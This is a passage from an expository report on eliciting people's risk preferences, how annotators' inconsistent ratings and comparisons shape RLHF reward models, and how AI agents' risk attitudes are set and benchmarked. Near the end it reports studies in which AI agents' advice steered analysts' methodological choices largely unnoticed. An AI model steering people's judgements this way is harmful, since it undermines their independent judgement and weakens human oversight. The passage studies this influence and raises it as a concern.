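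Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. This suggests that noise is not the main obstacle, because if it were, reliable measures would agree with each other noticeably better than unreliable ones. Agreement depended far more on whether both measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life. A developer should therefore ask people about decisions that closely resemble those the agent will make.

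Duplicate measurements correct only for errors that change from one answer to the next. Suppose a quarter of the variation in people's prices comes from their attitude to risk, a quarter from each person's habitual way of pricing, and half from noise. Suppose the same is true of choices, but with an unrelated habit. Each format then has a reliability of 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.25. The correction raises this correlation only to 0.5, even though the underlying attitude is identical in both formats. This is because each habit affects both duplicates in its format, so the correction treats it as part of a stable preference.

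A bias that affects everyone equally is even harder to detect. If every user priced the ticket $3 too low, no correlation would change. People who remember and repeat their first answer also make a measure look more reliable than it is. If a person's mood on the day shifts their answers to two different measures, the correction will exaggerate the agreement between them.

Averaging more answers reduces noise directly. If the errors are independent, the average of n equally reliable measurements has a reliability of

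nR / (1 + (n − 1)R).

Tasks have an average reliability of 0.25, so a developer would need 12 per user to reach 0.8. Three questions about stated willingness to take risks would be enough, since their reliability is 0.61. Few users would complete 12 tasks before booking a flight, so individual settings based on tasks alone look impractical unless the agent can also learn from decisions users make anyway.

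### Predicting behaviour elsewhere

There is less evidence about behaviour outside the task. In Frey's data, the frequency of risky activities had an average correlation of 0.13 with stated willingness and 0.03 with the tasks. Both correlations are weak, and the comparison favours stated willingness because people also reported their own activities, so someone who likes to appear daring may exaggerate on both.

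Combining many answers worked better than relying on a single task. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, which captures what many measures have in common, as researchers do with intelligence tests. It came mainly from people's stated willingness to take risks, and extended to specific activities such as smoking. It was highly reliable among the 109 people who returned six months later. This suggests that people have a lasting attitude to risk, even though a single task measures it poorly.

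Risk tasks have some predictive value. Csermely and Rabas cite research in which Holt and Laury's list helped explain smoking, heavy drinking and obesity. In their own experiment, people also divided €10 between a safe bond and a stock that would either multiply the money invested by 2.5 or lose it all. Five of the nine price lists helped predict how much people invested, as did simple questions about willingness to take risks. None of the lists significantly predicted bids in an auction once the analysis controlled for personality and background.

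The investment game was still a laboratory task with small stakes. Bagaïni and colleagues call for testing risk measures against records such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests, and note that few such studies exist. A developer could run a more relevant test by checking whether users' answers predict which plans they later approve or overrule.

### Showing people their inconsistencies

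Holzmeister and Stefan doubt that people regard their inconsistent answers as mistakes. If people did, the developer could ask them to choose again. After each task, the students in their study rated the riskiness of their choice from 1 to 7, and they gave higher ratings in tasks where their choices implied less risk aversion. Consistency had no detectable relationship with numeracy or understanding of the tasks. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that people deliberately took different risks in different tasks.

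The ratings show that people noticed the risk, but not that they wanted their attitude to vary. Each task offered a different set of gambles, so someone with a stable attitude could still choose a riskier gamble in one task than in another. The students also did not see that their choices implied conflicting values of r. Holzmeister and Stefan mention an experiment by Dulleck, Fooken and Fell in which only 8 of 78 people wanted to change a decision when given the chance. Letting people revise their answers may achieve little if they see nothing wrong with them.

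Showing people a rule that their answers break has more effect. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reported an experiment in which people first said which rules, such as transitivity and the independence axiom, they wanted their decisions to follow, and then chose between lotteries. Anyone whose choice broke a rule they had endorsed could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Many people wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit them.

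Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball took a similar approach with Cornell students, who made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The researchers pointed out choices that conflicted with expected utility, broke each conflict down into simple steps, and asked them to reconsider. The students' revised choices were more consistent with most of the principles tested.

There is a good case for giving more weight to answers that people revise after seeing how two of them fit together, which they may have missed when each question came alone. If someone picks a plan that is worse than the alternative in every respect and then corrects the choice, the developer can safely treat the first answer as a mistake.

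But people may also change an answer because the researcher seems to expect it. A rule like the independence axiom can sound compelling in the abstract, and someone who agreed to it a few minutes earlier may not want to look foolish by contradicting it. Consistency alone also doesn't show which preference the agent should follow. A user who took the sure $10 at full odds but the larger prize at reduced odds could satisfy expected utility by changing either answer, and the two changes would lead the agent to make opposite choices.

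A developer can reduce this pressure by showing users both answers without a label calling them inconsistent, and by making it as easy to keep both as to change one. The developer can then repeat the questions a week later, in a different format. Revised answers deserve more weight if they are more stable than the originals and agree better across formats. Revising doesn't guarantee such agreement. Most of Harbaugh's students changed at least one answer, but their choices and prices still disagreed.

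## What happens when these judgements train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system with a reward model built from human annotators' judgements. If annotators choose one plan but rate another higher, asking them to choose rather than rate can change what the system learns to do.

### From judgements to behaviour

In the usual version, an annotator sees a request x and two responses to it, and picks the better one. The developer then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe as the dominant approach:

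P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y. This is the logistic model of response noise with k set to 1. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely, by minimising the sum of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred. If 60% of annotators want the flight agent to buy today, the fitted gap between buying and waiting is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If 90% do, it is 2.20. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so only the gaps mean anything.

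The developer then trains the system to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024), the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the system in training, π_ref is the system as it was before, KL measures how far the two differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

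Suppose the agent was equally likely to buy or wait before training, and the gap is 0.41 in favour of buying. With β = 1, the trained agent buys 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 0.1, it buys 98% of the time, so a narrow majority among annotators can become almost uniform behaviour in the agent.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring plans

Annotators can judge results ("the agent saved $10") or whole plans ("the agent waits, with an even chance of saving $30"). What they judge determines which attitudes to risk the agent can learn.

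Suppose the reward model scores results, and the agent combines the scores with the chances. A plan L that leads to outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ has the expected reward

R(L) = p₁ · r(o₁) + p₂ · r(o₂) + … + pₙ · r(oₙ).

If plan L happens with probability q and plan M happens otherwise, the expected reward is q · R(L) + (1 − q) · R(M). Replacing L with another plan L′ gives q · R(L′) + (1 − q) · R(M). The M terms are identical, so mixing in M doesn't change whether L or L′ is better, as the independence axiom requires.

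The agent can still be risk averse in the economist's sense, because r($10) may be more than half of r($30) when saving nothing scores zero. But an agent that buys today when the booking site is reliable must also try to buy when the site will probably fail. No scores for the three results will make it switch to waiting, even if the certainty effect in users is real.

The developer also learns almost nothing about risk from comparisons of results. Everyone prefers saving $30 to saving $10, and saving $10 to saving nothing, so the answers vary only when people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model still turns the rate of mistakes into gaps between scores. The table sets the score for saving nothing to 0 and the score for saving $30 to 1.

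| Chose $30 over $10 | Chose $10 over nothing | Score for $10 | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.40 | Waiting |
| 99% | 99% | 0.50 | Neither |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.60 | Buying today |

A few misclicks per thousand answers would decide how cautious the agent is, whatever the annotators think about risk.

A reward model that scores descriptions of whole plans has no such limits. It can score a sure $10 above an even chance of $30, and a 20% chance of $10 below a 10% chance of $30, because it scores each of the four descriptions separately. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will then reproduce the certainty effect, even if the effect in the annotators' answers was only noise or a result of the wording.

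The developer could also score results in more detail. If "saved nothing after turning down a sure $10" scores lower than "saved nothing because the site failed", an agent that maximises expected reward can buy in the first situation and wait in the second. However, annotators would then have to judge many more outcomes, taking into account how each one came about.

### Ratings are not quite prices

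A comparison between two described plans is a choice task. A rating resembles pricing, because the annotator looks at one plan and gives a number. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained reward models on both kinds of answer. For ratings, they converted each score from 1 to 7 into a number a′ between 0 and 1 and minimised

(σ(f(x, y)) − a′)²,

where f(x, y) is the reward model's score.

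Suppose the flight agent can save $10 for certain or take a 10% chance of saving $120. When 100 annotators compare the plans, 65 prefer the certain saving. But when they rate each plan separately, the gamble gets the higher average rating because the $120 impresses them.

| Judgement | $10 for certain | 10% chance of $120 | Gap between scores | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 65% chose it | 35% chose it | 0.62 for the sure saving | Buys today |
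| Rating, 1 to 7 | 4.6 on average | 5.0 on average | 0.29 for the long shot | Waits |

The same people have produced two agents that do opposite things, and neither reward model shows any sign of a problem.

This example is hypothetical, and the classic experiments on preference reversals support it only indirectly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Lichtenstein and Slovic for the claim that people choose one option while rating the other higher, but those experiments asked people for prices, not ratings. The leading explanation for why people put high prices on long shots depends on the price and the prize both being in dollars, so it may not apply to ratings on a seven-point scale.

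Ratings have other problems that prices lack. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum found that ratings depend more than prices do on the other gambles in the set. A coarse rating scale also produces many ties. Annotators usually judge a plan for somebody else, with none of their own money at stake, so no payment rule rewards an honest rating. The obvious test is to have the same people compare and rate the same risky plans.

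### When a close vote means a hard question

The Bradley–Terry model converts a nearly even vote into a small difference in value. This is correct if people waver because the options are about equally good. But Shubatt and Yang's work on lotteries suggests that people also waver when options are hard to compare, and then the small difference is misleading.

Suppose annotators compare three options in pairs: a sure $11, a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $30. The two sure sums are easy to compare, so 99% pick the $11, but comparing either sum with the gamble is hard.

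| Comparison | Chose the first option | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| $11 or $10 | 99% | 83% |
| $10 or the gamble | 60% | 44% |
| $11 or the gamble | 62% | 78% |

If each comparison appears equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the options by their total wins. This puts the gamble above the sure $10, although 60% of annotators preferred the $10, because the $10 loses nearly every comparison with $11, while the gamble loses neither of its comparisons by a wide margin.

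Pukdee and colleagues prove when this kind of misfit occurs. The model can reproduce the choices exactly only if each response can be assigned a single strength so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. In the example, the odds are 99 to 1 for $11 over $10 and 1.5 to 1 for $10 over the gamble. The odds for $11 over the gamble would therefore have to be 99 × 1.5, or 148.5 to 1, but they are about 1.6 to 1.

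Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, training finds the closest choice probabilities the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer left out the question about $11 and $10, the sure $10 would again score higher than the gamble.

They also show that training needs fewer comparisons when the gaps are large and the comparisons link all the responses together, which makes easy questions attractive to anyone on a budget. For risky plans, though, a dataset of mostly easy questions can distort the scores on the few hard questions that reveal how cautious people are.

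### How consistent annotators are

Bansal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two formats, using language models that are now long outdated. For 500 pairs of text responses, 13 annotators rated each response separately and another 13 compared the two. The researchers converted the ratings into a verdict on each pair and reported that the two formats gave different results about 60% of the time.

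| Verdicts from the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same, including ties | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The 60% disagreement between the formats greatly overstates how often the format changes someone's mind. Most of it comes from ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Different people also answered in each format, so some of the disagreement is between people. One annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. The same scoring gives about 63% agreement between the formats. The format might still have some effect, because majorities and averages should agree with each other more often than one person agrees with a majority.

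Their other experiment is more worrying for developers, because training on comparisons appeared better than training on ratings only when people also judged the results by comparison. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses, those based on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and those based on ratings 39.2%, against 33.9% for a random pick. When people rated the responses instead, the two methods improved on the random pick by similar amounts, 4.3 and 5 points.

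Even within one format, the same person's answers change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people each answered at least 300 questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

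On three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so only 86–88% of the time. At that rate, two answers from the same person to the same question would match about 80% of the time, which is typical for choices between gambles. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Inattention doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. People were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar priority (a correlation of 0.43). This supports the Bradley–Terry idea that close choices are noisier, but the evidence is partly circular because Boerstler and colleagues estimated the priorities from all of a person's answers, including the inconsistent ones, which pull the two patients' estimated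 priorities closer together.

The changes were large enough to affect a trained model. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed 89% of the time. A developer who surveys each user once could easily mistake a passing variation in a user's answers for a personal preference.

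Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that many answers don't reflect a preference at all. In the PRISM dataset, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

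They divide answers into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

- **Non-attitudes**, where the person has no preference to report. Developers should drop these or give them less weight.
- **Constructed preferences**, which contain some information, although developers should improve the question.
- **Measurement artefacts**, such as misreading the task. Developers should fix the task or screen annotators.
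- **Genuine preferences**, which developers can train on.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange clearly different ratings, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based these labels partly on the content of the exchange, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a view about, so the labels aren't independent evidence of what the annotators were thinking. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, they can't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

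Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings in one direction, which averaging won't remove. But someone who gives almost every prompt 95 out of 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could produce some of this pattern. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing less consistent annotators produces a better reward model.

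Bansal's annotators compared text, Boerstler's participants compared patients, and Ghafouri's data consisted of ratings of text. These studies show that annotators are inconsistent in the kinds of judgement that train AI systems, but none asked people to judge plans with stated chances of success. The laboratory evidence on gambles makes it reasonable to infer that judgements of such plans would be at least as inconsistent.

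### Borrowing from prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues built prospect theory into the training objective itself. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. It has no separate reward model. A response's reward r is the logarithm of how much more likely the system is to produce it now than before training. The loss for each labelled response is

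λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if it is desirable, and λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is undesirable.

The reference point z₀ reflects how far the system has moved on average. The curve flattens on both sides of z₀, like prospect theory's value function, so training pushes hardest on responses near z₀. The two λs can make undesirable responses count for more than desirable ones, as losses count for more than gains in prospect theory.

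In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. It did so with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) emphasises that KTO can handle very unbalanced data.

These results concern the quality of text and don't show that KTO captures anyone's attitude to risk. Its "gains" and "losses" are changes in how likely the system is to write a response, and are unrelated to what a user could win or lose. Ethayarajh and colleagues also leave out probability weighting, since people never see the full range of responses a model might give. An agent trained with KTO could still misjudge a 10% chance of saving $120 the way its annotators did.

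Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, apply a similar loss to safety. People compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour and separately label each one safe or unsafe. The system learns to behave in the ways people preferred, subject to a constraint based on the safety labels. In continuous control tasks, this method earned high rewards while staying safe, and outperformed existing methods.

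Keeping safety separate is useful because a large reward can't simply cancel out a danger. But the weights on safe and unsafe behaviour depend on the number of examples of each in the data and on a setting the developer chooses, so they don't measure how much people dislike losses. We also can't tell from a yes-or-no label how likely an accident has to be before a plan counts as unsafe.

### Discounting suspect answers

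Another approach keeps the logistic model but stops treating every answer as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let k, which measures how closely answers follow utility, vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's answer, and

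k = σ(s · (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which k reaches one half and s sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose 75% of annotators choose a biased answer and 25% choose the correct one. The ordinary model scores the biased answer 1.10 higher. If k is 0.1 for the biased choices and 0.9 for the correct ones, the model instead scores the correct answer 1.68 higher.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated annotators who usually picked the biased answer. Models trained with a varying k were significantly less likely to prefer biased responses, without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

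Those questions had a known best answer, but a choice between $10 for certain and an even chance of $30 has none. If the language model classified choosing the sure $10 as an error caused by the certainty effect, it could make the agent wait even though three-quarters of users wanted it to buy. The method would then replace users' attitude to risk with the one the language model treats as correct.

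Varying k for difficulty seems safer than varying it for bias, because it doesn't require a view on which answer is right. In the example with $11, $10 and the gamble, the model would fit all three votes exactly if k were about 55 times higher for the two sure sums. Votes alone aren't enough to estimate that ratio, but repeated answers and response times could help.

### What annotators believe about the agent

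Some answers that look cautious may instead reflect doubts about the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a poor one. An annotator who wrongly assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and the agent trained on that preference may drive off the cliff.

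In their model, the annotator judges each action by how well the agent would do afterwards if it behaved as the annotator expects. For two actions in the same situation, this gives

P(risky over safe) = σ(k · (Q_b(risky) − Q_b(safe))),

where Q_b is the total reward the annotator expects from taking that action and leaving the rest to the agent. In their simplest case, the safe action earns nothing, while the risky one leads to an equally large win or loss depending on what the agent does next. Preferring the risky action makes sense only if the agent will win more than half the time.

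A human study supported the idea, since priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, training usually worked best when the annotators' beliefs were close to the theory's ideal beliefs, and assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the flight problem, and it shows how easily a developer could misread the answers. If users think the agent will miss one sale in three, an even chance of saving $30 becomes a one-in-three chance, worth $10 on average. Even someone indifferent to risk would then have no reason to wait. Telling annotators how often the agent succeeds is an easy precaution, and asking what success rate they assumed would show whether it worked.

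### Combining formats and changing the question

A developer could use both ratings and comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best few items in a large pool with a limited budget. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are cheap and quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they are poor at ordering items of similar quality. Comparisons order similar items better, but are wasted on pairs in which neither item has a chance of being selected. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm can therefore start mainly with ratings and shift to comparisons as the leading candidates emerge. It beat the existing methods in simulations.

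The simulated evaluators had one underlying value for each item, which both formats measured with noise. If people systematically rate long shots too highly, that assumption fails, and the algorithm will combine two conflicting answers into a score that matches neither. Early ratings could also remove a cautious plan before anyone compared it with a gamble. The method uses a budget well when the formats agree, so a developer should first check whether they do on a sample of safe and risky plans.

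Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes they do, instead of fitting the model to their answers. In their driving game, the driver loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. In one version, tunnels send the car to a random exit, and one exit takes away 50 points and ends the game. Someone comparing two drives could judge them by the points actually earned, or by whether the driver made good decisions given the odds. Most reward learning assumes people judge by the points earned, which would favour a reckless driver who got lucky.

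They tried three ways of steering people towards a particular standard:

- Showing annotators the quantity they were supposed to use brought their answers close to the target. This isn't possible in practice, because computing the quantity requires knowing the reward function that the developer is trying to learn.
- Training annotators to apply the standard also worked well. In a follow-up where they had to apply it to a new task, however, their answers failed to fit one of the models at all, perhaps because the process was too tiring.
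- Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some standards in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. They don't model risk aversion, and this distinction is hard to maintain for risky plans. If the developer trains annotators to judge each plan by its average result, the annotators will prefer an even chance of saving $30 to a sure saving of $10. Their answers will fit the reward model better, but a user who would rather have the sure $10 will get an agent that waits for the chance to save $30.

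## Setting and checking an AI agent's attitude to risk

Even a developer who knew every user's attitude to risk would have to decide how far the agent should follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developer sets the attitude or allows only a narrow range. A proxy would buy today for a cautious user and wait for a bold one, whereas a tool would do much the same for both. People who act for others work under both arrangements. A personal assistant and a client can agree on how the assistant should act, while a lawyer also has to meet the standards of the profession.

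### Measuring the user

A proxy needs information about its user, and Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways of using it. The agent can imitate the user's decisions, follow a description of the user's attitude to risk in its instructions, or rely on a model of the user's preferences. The information could come from questionnaires, past behaviour, data about the wider population, or hypothetical choices presented in formats such as price lists and random pairs of lotteries.

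They argue that some of these methods are much more reliable and valid than others. In their view, hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, and different ways of eliciting them give inconsistent results. They suggest starting by sorting users into general risk classes instead of training a model on each person's preferences.

Broad classes suit weak data, but many users will still end up in the wrong class. In Bagaïni's surveys, gambles and similar tasks had an average reliability of 0.25. If scores are normally distributed and the developer splits users into a cautious half and a bold half, one such task will misplace about a third of them, compared with half if they were assigned at random. Past behaviour is real but ambiguous. Someone who always books early may dislike risk, or may have an employer who requires early booking.

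### Following the user or setting limits

The case for a proxy is that people's attitudes to risk affect what they do and what they will approve. A user who would have turned down a gamble may stop trusting an agent that takes it, even if the agent does well on average. The developer also has no special knowledge of how much a user minds losing $10.

The case for limits is strongest when someone other than the user could get hurt. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an agent matched to a reckless user may be a serious threat and may leave nobody accountable for the harm. A reckless agent can also expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. These concerns matter little when an agent gambles with its user's $10, but a great deal when it drives a car.

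A developer might also override a cautious answer for the user's own benefit. Suppose the agent books 100 trips. Buying early every time saves $1,000, while waiting every time saves $1,500 on average. If the sales are independent, the chance that waiting saves less than $1,000 is below one in 2,000. Someone with square-root utility would then much rather have the agent wait on all 100 trips, despite preferring the sure $10 on a single trip. But if one airline's pricing policy decides whether any of the sales happen, waiting could save nothing. Asking users about the total savings would be better than inferring their wishes from one trip.

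When society sets limits on an AI agent's risk-taking, the public's tolerance for uncertainty matters. Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and their co-authors surveyed 3,049 Canadians and Americans from an opt-in panel in November 2023, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. An experiment in the survey varied the stated chance that a company's adoption of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. ScienceBlog reports that women supported adoption almost as strongly as men when the chance was 100%. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's 2.98. Women were also more likely to take a sure $1,000 over an even chance of $2,000.

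Cutting the chance from 100% to 30% makes adoption worse on average as well as less certain, so a fall in support doesn't by itself show risk aversion. The widening gap between women and men is more informative, although women may also expect to lose more if things go badly, because they hold more of the jobs that AI could disrupt. A better test of risk aversion would compare support for a company certain to add 30 jobs with support for one that has a 30% chance of adding 100. The respondents were also judging companies rather than telling an agent how to spend their money.

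### Asking for approval

A developer can have the agent ask the user before doing anything risky, instead of fixing the agent's attitude to risk in advance. But a request for approval is also a question about risk, so its wording and format could affect the user's answer.

Suppose 300 of a user's photos are damaged. One repair is certain to recover 100 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 300 and otherwise recovers none. The agent proposes the certain repair, and could describe it in either of these ways:

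- "This repair will recover 100 photos. The alternative has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 300 and a two-in-three chance of recovering none."
- "This repair will lose 200 photos. The alternative has a one-in-three chance of losing none and a two-in-three chance of losing all 300."

If wording mattered as much here as it did when Klein's team repeated the disease problem, approval would fall by a little under 30 percentage points, for example from 65% to just under 40%. This is an inference from a hypothetical problem about lives, and users might react differently when the risk is to their own photos.

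The format of the agent's question could matter too, because the students in Harbaugh's study put a much higher price on avoiding an unlikely loss than their choices implied. People facing a 10% chance of a $20 fee could let an agent spend $4 to remove it if the agent asks for the most it may pay, but refuse if it asks them to approve $2. This is also an inference, because the students were answering for themselves, not instructing an agent.

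For an important decision, the agent could repeat the request in the other wording. If the user approves one version and refuses the other, the agent doesn't have a clear instruction. Doing this for every flight would tire users, who may then approve anything.

### Judgements formed with an AI's help

An agent that asks for approval often recommends a plan as well. Choi, Kim and colleagues measured how much an AI's recommendation changes the risks people take in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026). They asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, assigned at random, and could revise the portfolio.

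Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, making about half of the suggested adjustment. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect.

At that rate, someone who would put 40% of their pension into shares on their own will choose about 47% if their agent recommends 60%. A developer who records 47% as the user's own attitude to risk is partly measuring the agent's advice.

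Experts can be even more responsive. *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls* is a trial published in October 2026 by three Anthropic researchers, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional group of farms. They made four decisions about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers randomly chose which option each agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and drop it if the evidence went the other way.

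The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms the evaluation should cover to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. On average, analysts therefore chose an option 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and 14% when it argued against it, a difference of about 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already stated a view switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

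The influence on the final recommendation was smaller. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of the others. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a one-sided p-value of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main analysis, so this effect is less certain.

These were choices about statistical methods, not risk, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents stronger leanings than they might normally have. It also isn't a mistake to follow a good argument for a reasonable option. But people may not notice the influence, which is a concern for oversight. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% credited the agent. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

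People may defer to human advisers as much as to AI. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from either a human expert or a personal AI, and 0.65 to advice from a company's AI. The AI estimates are uncertain enough that all three weights could be equal. But an AI system can influence far more people than one expert can, and it could push them all in the same direction.

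Advice can also give people an opinion they didn't have before. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Seeing a deliberately wrong AI suggestion made them much less likely to say they didn't know, and nearly doubled their confidence. If the same happens with risky plans, a user with no settled view may give a confident approval that mostly repeats the agent's recommendation.

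An AI assistant's advice can affect training data as well as approvals. If annotators use an assistant to compare plans, the reward model may learn the assistant's attitude to risk instead of theirs. The simplest precaution is to record people's answers before they see any advice. A developer can also randomise the advice for a small sample, as Choi and colleagues did, to estimate how much it changes the answers.

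### Giving models the same tests

The agent also has an attitude to risk, at least in the sense that its choices follow a pattern. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, published in November 2026, reports how a team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tested this pattern. In the basic test, a model chooses either a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens or a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The team presented each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times and estimated the model's certainty equivalent.

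A risk-neutral model would refuse a sure 9 tokens and accept a sure 11. At exactly 10 it could choose either option, so its estimated certainty equivalent could be from about 9.5 to 10.5.

The team then checked whether the certainty equivalent stayed the same under changes that shouldn't matter, including reversing the order of the options, showing the sure amounts together or separately, rewording the prompt in 37 ways and adding 31 different pieces of irrelevant information. The table gives the results in tokens. The first row of numbers shows the standard deviation when nothing changed, and the other rows show the largest differences between versions. For rewording and added information, the team left out the most variable fifth of the results.

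| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added information | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the answer | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

These numbers measure variation, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models, although the accompanying text describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models". Showing the sure amounts separately instead of together changed its certainty equivalent by almost 15% of the gamble's average payoff.

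OpenAI's full-size models became more stable and more risk neutral over time. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Smaller models changed less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they were also close to risk neutral.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the agent is for. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which corresponds to 7.2 tokens here. GPT-4.1 valued this gamble more like a typical student than its successors do. The comparison is rough because tokens aren't money. Still, a model can give nearly the same answer every time and be a poor proxy for a cautious user.

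The Rethink Priorities team suggests that newer models are more stable because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models did come closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier.

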